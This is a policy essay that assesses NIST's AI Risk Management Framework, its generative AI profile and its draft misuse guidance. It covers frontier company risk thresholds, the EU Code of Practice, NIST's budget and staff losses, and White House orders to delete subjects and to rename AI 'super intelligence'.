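*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST, 2024) lists twelve risks. The first is that models could make it easier to obtain or design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, particularly for people without scientific training. NIST plays this down somewhat, citing research that found language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers, and noting that an attacker would still need expertise and materials. It is more wary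 of specialised AI tools for biological design.

That research covered models that are now very old. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse because neither company could rule out that its model would meaningfully help with it.

The profile's suggested actions are more useful than its risk description. NIST suggests that companies write a test plan for weapons and cyberattack capabilities before they develop highly capable models. It also suggests that they set minimum thresholds for approving a release, though companies still choose those thresholds themselves. Other suggestions are to involve national security professionals where appropriate and to have a plan to halt development or deployment. The profile repeats the framework's grounds for calling a risk unacceptable, but replaces "catastrophic risks are present" with "large-scale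 risks could occur", which is if anything broader.

Loss of control is not among the twelve risks. The nearest entries concern people relying too much on a system, and one suggested action is to make sure that a company can deactivate its systems. NIST explains that it kept to risks with empirical evidence and did not consider "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This is a natural choice for a measurement laboratory, but it suits catastrophic risks badly because the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Barrett and colleagues had warned against this kind of omission.

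### The unfinished guidance on misuse

On the day it published the profile, NIST also released AI 800-1, draft voluntary guidance that directly addresses the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that people can use to cause harm. The AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit now called CAISI, wrote the guidance. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) describes it as offering approaches to reducing risks such as threats to national security.

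The Software & Information Industry Association raised the measurement problem in its comments on the first draft. It wanted NIST to give technical guidance where it could and to label the remaining practices "aspirational". NIST released a second draft in January 2025. The Center for AI Policy welcomed the draft's fuller advice for companies along the supply chain in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

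The comment period ended on March 15, 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST appears not to have released a final version since. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that the guide was still an active initiative as of August 2025.

### Can other people fill the gaps?

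NIST's defenders can fairly answer that the agency wrote the AI RMF for every kind of AI. A chapter on biological weapons would be useless to a retailer, and specialists can put such material in a profile.

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) compare three ways of organising safety work at frontier companies: by function, by stage of development and by type of attack. They recommend starting with functions because the AI RMF already exists and is the most detailed resource of the three. Its generality even helps, since clear responsibilities and good oversight are useful against risks that nobody has foreseen.

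They also want several independent safeguards for each important risk. They cite a US bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb failed or disengaged, and a single switch prevented an explosion.

Ee and colleagues say the AI RMF doesn't focus on frontier safety and needs tailoring. For cybersecurity, NIST has a catalogue of over 1,000 specific safeguards, but in 2023 nothing similar existed for frontier AI. To fill part of this gap, they turn to a draft profile for general-purpose AI by Barrett and others at Berkeley. Under the draft, developers should set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, have testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities, and check the results before each major decision to proceed. The Berkeley group published the finished profile later that year, and has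 since updated it and written another for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

The Berkeley profile shows that outsiders can add serious guidance on catastrophic risks to NIST's structure. It doesn't help much with reluctant companies, which can follow the AI RMF without using the profile.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, also call the AI RMF "a strong foundation" and ask for six additions based on the nuclear industry. One is guidance on avoiding the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, a habit researchers identified in Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster. Another is open documentation of how a company trades risk against its other aims.

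Kierans and colleagues also argue that the suggested plan to halt may already matter in court. American judges can find a company negligent for skipping a reasonable precaution even if its whole industry skips it. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. They infer that a frontier developer with no plan to halt may be breaching its duty of care, and report that many developers appear to have none. A court might well agree, but a plan to halt needs a trigger, and a company could write one that it never expects to reach.

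### Thresholds in company policies and in Europe

Some companies have gone further than NIST asks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had by then published policies with capability thresholds. These three companies mostly considered whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely the harm was.

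The practice has since spread. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by independent experts, found that twelve companies published or updated such policies during 2025, and that the policies differ in the risks they cover and how they define thresholds. Companies can also weaken their policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

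The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is stricter. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign have to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable levels of risk in advance, normally in terms of what a model can do, and justify which levels they accept. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

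The Code doesn't set a numerical limit on risk either, so Companies A and B could both sign it and still reach different decisions. But Company A would have to explain its choice to the AI Office, which can demand documents and impose fines.

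## Can NIST keep the framework up to date and politically neutral?

NIST could fill many of these gaps by revising the text. It calls the AI RMF a "living document" and promised to update it as the technology changed and users reported their experience, but it hasn't yet published a second version. NIST may lack the money and staff to write one, and the White House has told the agency what to leave out.

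### The budget

In some years, Congress adds large sums to NIST's budget for earmarks, which are outside projects that individual lawmakers choose, so the total doesn't show how much NIST can spend on its own work. The table lists earmarks separately, in millions of dollars. The figures come from two slide decks by NIST's budget staff, Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2025) and Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), and from NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

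| Fiscal year | Total | Total without earmarks | NIST's laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, enacted | 1,627 | 1,233 | 891 |
| 2024, enacted | 1,460 | 1,157 | 857 |
| 2025, enacted | 1,157 | 1,157 | 857 |
| 2026, president's request | 832 | 832 | 707 |
| 2026, enacted | 1,847 | 1,184 | 844 |
| 2027, president's request | 854 | 854 | 729 |
| 2027, House draft | 1,300 | 1,025 | 725 |

The 2026 total is high only because it includes $663 million of earmarks. Without them, NIST's funding has barely changed since 2024, and its laboratories' funding has fallen about 5% since 2023, before adjusting for inflation. But Congress rejected the deep cut that President Trump requested for 2026, and may do so again. Senate appropriators proposed $1.1 billion for NIST in November, and Congress faces a December 11 deadline (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

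AI has fared better in NIST's budget than most of the agency's other work. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $51 million for AI in 2025, $56 million in 2026, and a requested $73 million in 2027. In the same document, the administration proposes cutting quantum research by about a third and basic measurement research by a fifth.

But the AI RMF would get almost none of the increase. Nearly all of it would go to CAISI, which tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and is separate from the laboratory that leads the framework. The request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million, and the budget for NIST's other AI work from $45 million to $46 million. NIST's budget tables don't show how much of the $45 million, or of the $1 million increase, is for the framework. The submission's measure of the benefit is the number of CAISI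 evaluation reports on frontier models, which would be eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

### Staff and buildings

NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, according to Szakal. In *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, Zhang (2026) found from federal personnel data that more than 700 had left by the end of the year and that the workforce had shrunk by 17%. The data show no completed formal layoffs at NIST, and only about 80 people left through the government's main resignation scheme. The administration froze hiring, so NIST could replace few of those who left.

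The laboratory responsible for the AI RMF lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left in early 2026. Its director, Kevin Stine, said the cuts were "forcing a very focused discussion on prioritization" and that emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would come first, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory also lost the chief of its computer security division and other senior people there. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that NIST's work on risk management would suffer from "a loss of critical institutional knowledge".

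In 2025, NIST seems to have been shorter of staff than of money for its AI work. It committed only $38 million of the $51 million it had for AI that year, and it had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of 67 full-time workers. A hiring freeze could explain this, although agencies also carry money over for more ordinary reasons, such as receiving their budgets late.

NIST's buildings are in poor condition. The National Academies' *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (2023) reports that 63% of research facilities on the two main campuses fell below the Commerce Department's standard. Staff had to work around leaks, power failures and unstable temperatures, which cut their productivity by 10% to 40%. In March 2026, NIST still had a $678 million backlog of essential maintenance, according to *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness*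 (Vanek, 2026).

NIST's decaying buildings are a much more serious problem for a physicist who needs a vibration-free room than for the AI RMF, which NIST can write in an ordinary office. The buildings affect the framework mainly because they also need funding. NIST's plan called for $300 million to $400 million a year in construction for twelve years, plus maintenance, according to Physics Today's *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities*. Apart from earmarks, Congress gave NIST $128 million for its buildings in 2026.

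### Does a shortage explain the delay?

NIST can keep the framework up to date and politically neutral only in part. It published a good deal about AI in 2026. In July, it unveiled a platform for grading AI models on data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The same month, it released draft templates for the documentation that companies publish about their AI systems. It also took comments until October on a general framework for evaluating AI systems. In November, it published a draft guide to attacks on machine learning, with new material on AI agents (NIST, 2026).

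Different teams wrote these documents, and several are still drafts. Even so, an agency that can write about attacks on AI agents could probably have added a few pages about agents to its 2023 framework. The small budget makes a thorough revision harder, but it doesn't explain why NIST hasn't published even a modest one.

Low priority cannot fully explain the delay either, because the White House itself ordered a revision in July 2025. Deleting a few words would take NIST little time. NIST may be planning a larger rewrite, or may find this revision politically awkward, but both are guesses.

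### Senator Cruz's objection

The political dispute began before Trump returned to office. In July 2024, days after NIST released its generative AI profile, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, attacked it at a Senate Commerce Committee meeting. He complained that NIST's "extraordinary" risks included misinformation, environmental impacts and the worsening of "historical, societal and systemic biases", according to MeriTalk.

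In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz argued more broadly that large AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products and place former employees in government to write frameworks for "responsible" use. He said the resulting rules protect those companies from smaller competitors. He preferred narrow laws against specific harms, such as his own bill on fake explicit images of real people.

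This argument is stronger against a licensing law than against the AI RMF, since a start-up can ignore a voluntary framework. It becomes somewhat stronger against the AI RMF when states or government buyers start to rely on the framework, because a large company can afford the paperwork more easily than a start-up can.

The committee adopted an amendment from Cruz to a bill on AI innovation. MeriTalk described it as a statement telling agencies not to issue AI guidance that treats one race or sex as inherently superior, or the United States as fundamentally racist or sexist. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, quoted a much broader part, which would have barred federal guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments".

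Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The retailer tests for this by checking whether its CV ranker shortlists fewer people over fifty. The amendment would therefore have stopped NIST from recommending one of the most useful tests of a hiring tool. Congress never passed the bill, and its sponsors introduced a new version in February 2026.

### From safety institute to CAISI

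The 2024 bill would also have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. President Biden had created the institute by executive order, so a later president could change or close it. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The press reported that year that the institute had told its research partners to drop terms such as "AI fairness". These reports are weak evidence without confirmation from NIST.

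Much of the security work has survived. In its 2027 submission, NIST wants CAISI to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, work that would suit a safety institute. But it also wants CAISI to promote "global adoption of American AI", and asks for $5 million for research and evaluations promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

"American values" are at least as hard to measure as equity. If NIST should stay out of contested politics, as Cruz argued, it should avoid this phrase as well.

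### The order to delete three subjects

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. One of its more than 90 policies called for the Commerce Department to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025).

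If NIST takes this literally, little of version 1.0 will change. The executive summary contains none of the three terms, though it calls for technology that is "equitable and accountable" and mentions risks to the environment and the planet. The clearest candidate for removal is in the Core, where one of the 19 categories recommends that companies prioritize diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce. Two of the 72 subcategories also recommend teams from diverse backgrounds.

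Removing the forbidden subjects would cut more from the generative AI profile than from the AI RMF itself. Three of the profile's twelve risks overlap with those subjects: information integrity (which covers false content and disinformation campaigns), environmental impacts, and harmful bias. NIST attached suggested actions to each. However, the instruction names only the AI RMF, so NIST might leave the profile alone.

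The White House also didn't tell NIST to remove "bias" or "fairness". If NIST reads its instructions narrowly, the retailer's comparison of age groups would stay in the framework, but a broad reading might lead it to weaken its whole treatment of fairness. Which reading NIST adopts depends largely on how cautious its staff are.

NIST posted a notice on the AIRC website that a revised version "is in progress", and the notice was still there in August 2026. No new version had appeared by early December, more than sixteen months after the order. NIST took about eighteen months to write version 1.0 from scratch.

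### For and against the deletions

The best argument for the deletions is that NIST's authority comes from measurement. NIST can explain how to test whether a CV ranker predicts job performance, but it can't determine by measurement how diverse a company's workforce should be. Addressing misinformation requires somebody to decide what is false, and many conservatives don't trust government officials to do so fairly. In the Action Plan, the White House said AI systems the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas", according to Andrews in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

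Business groups liked the plan. The US Chamber of Commerce called it "forward-thinking", and the Business Software Alliance was pleased that NIST and CAISI would keep their role in standards. But in the reactions Andrews quotes, neither group defended the deletions.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, saw no reason to weaken the framework by removing "some of the real risks that AI poses". He also used the supporters' free-speech argument against the changes, objecting that the government should not act as "a Ministry of AI Truth".

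Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic told the Bulletin that the White House had misread the evidence on bias. AI systems make mistakes in every political direction. Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, while other systems drew doctors overwhelmingly as white men. Kortz says this happens because the models don't understand why the founders were all white and doctors aren't. A company would need much the same tests to catch either mistake, so conservatives annoyed by Gemini also have a reason to keep guidance on bias.

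The case for deletion is strongest for the workforce category. Testing a CV ranker is a more direct way to improve it than having a varied team, though supporters can argue that such a team notices more problems. The case is much weaker for false content. A faked video of a company's chief executive announcing a bankruptcy is harmful under any government, and NIST can advise on detecting it without judging political opinions.

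Critics also worry about NIST's reputation. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked Congress to give more money to NIST, which they called a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards. The signers included the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, Workday and a software trade association. Groups with such different interests will accept NIST's definitions only if they think nobody has manipulated them. NIST's AI programme still describes itself as a "neutral convener of organizations with disparate views".

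This description is harder to believe after an order to remove subjects from a text that hundreds of people commented on. If the next president restores those subjects, companies will have less reason to build their procedures around NIST's wording. But there is little sign of lasting damage so far. The 26 organisations still wanted NIST to lead when they wrote their letter, nine months after the Action Plan.

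### "Super intelligence"

The September 2026 order to use the term "super intelligence" affects more of NIST's text than the Action Plan does, but changes its meaning less. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that it covers websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI, which includes systems such as the retailer's CV ranker.

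NIST has largely complied. It issued its November draft on machine learning as a "NIST SI Report" about "Agentic SI Systems". NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), about risk guidance for whole organisations, lists super intelligence beside cybersecurity and privacy. The changes are patchy, and the AI programme's renamed web page still contains both terms.

Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, so a reader could easily take a NIST guide to SI risks for a guide to such systems, which the AI RMF barely covers. Congress also asked NIST for common definitions, and the new term matches neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws that cite the framework. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress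 to do the same. If NIST publishes its revision under a new title, lawyers may have to argue about whether it is the document that a state law cites.

### Would a statute be safer?

The White House ordered changes to the AI RMF with one sentence in a plan, which it could not have done with a statute. NIST is also badly placed to resist. The president appoints its director, currently Arvind Raman, whom the Senate confirmed in May 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Gates and Szakal show that NIST's budget request passes through the Commerce Department and the White House, which align it with the administration's priorities.

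Kerry praised voluntary guidance for its flexibility, but the same flexibility lets a president rewrite the guidance, and that risk is hard to remove without losing the flexibility. So far NIST has received political instructions but hasn't published an update, so the framework has been exposed to political pressure without gaining much from being easy to revise.

Putting the framework into statute would keep a president from changing it alone, but Congress could still write its own politics into the text. If Congress had passed Cruz's amendment, NIST could not have recommended tests for disparate impact even under a president who wanted them, and only another act of Congress could have lifted the ban. Detailed technical advice would also become outdated if it were written into law.

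Congress could instead leave the wording to NIST but require the agency to publish each proposed change, take comments and give technical reasons before adopting it. A president could still push for deletions, but NIST would have to defend them in public. These requirements would also slow useful updates, such as those on AI agents.
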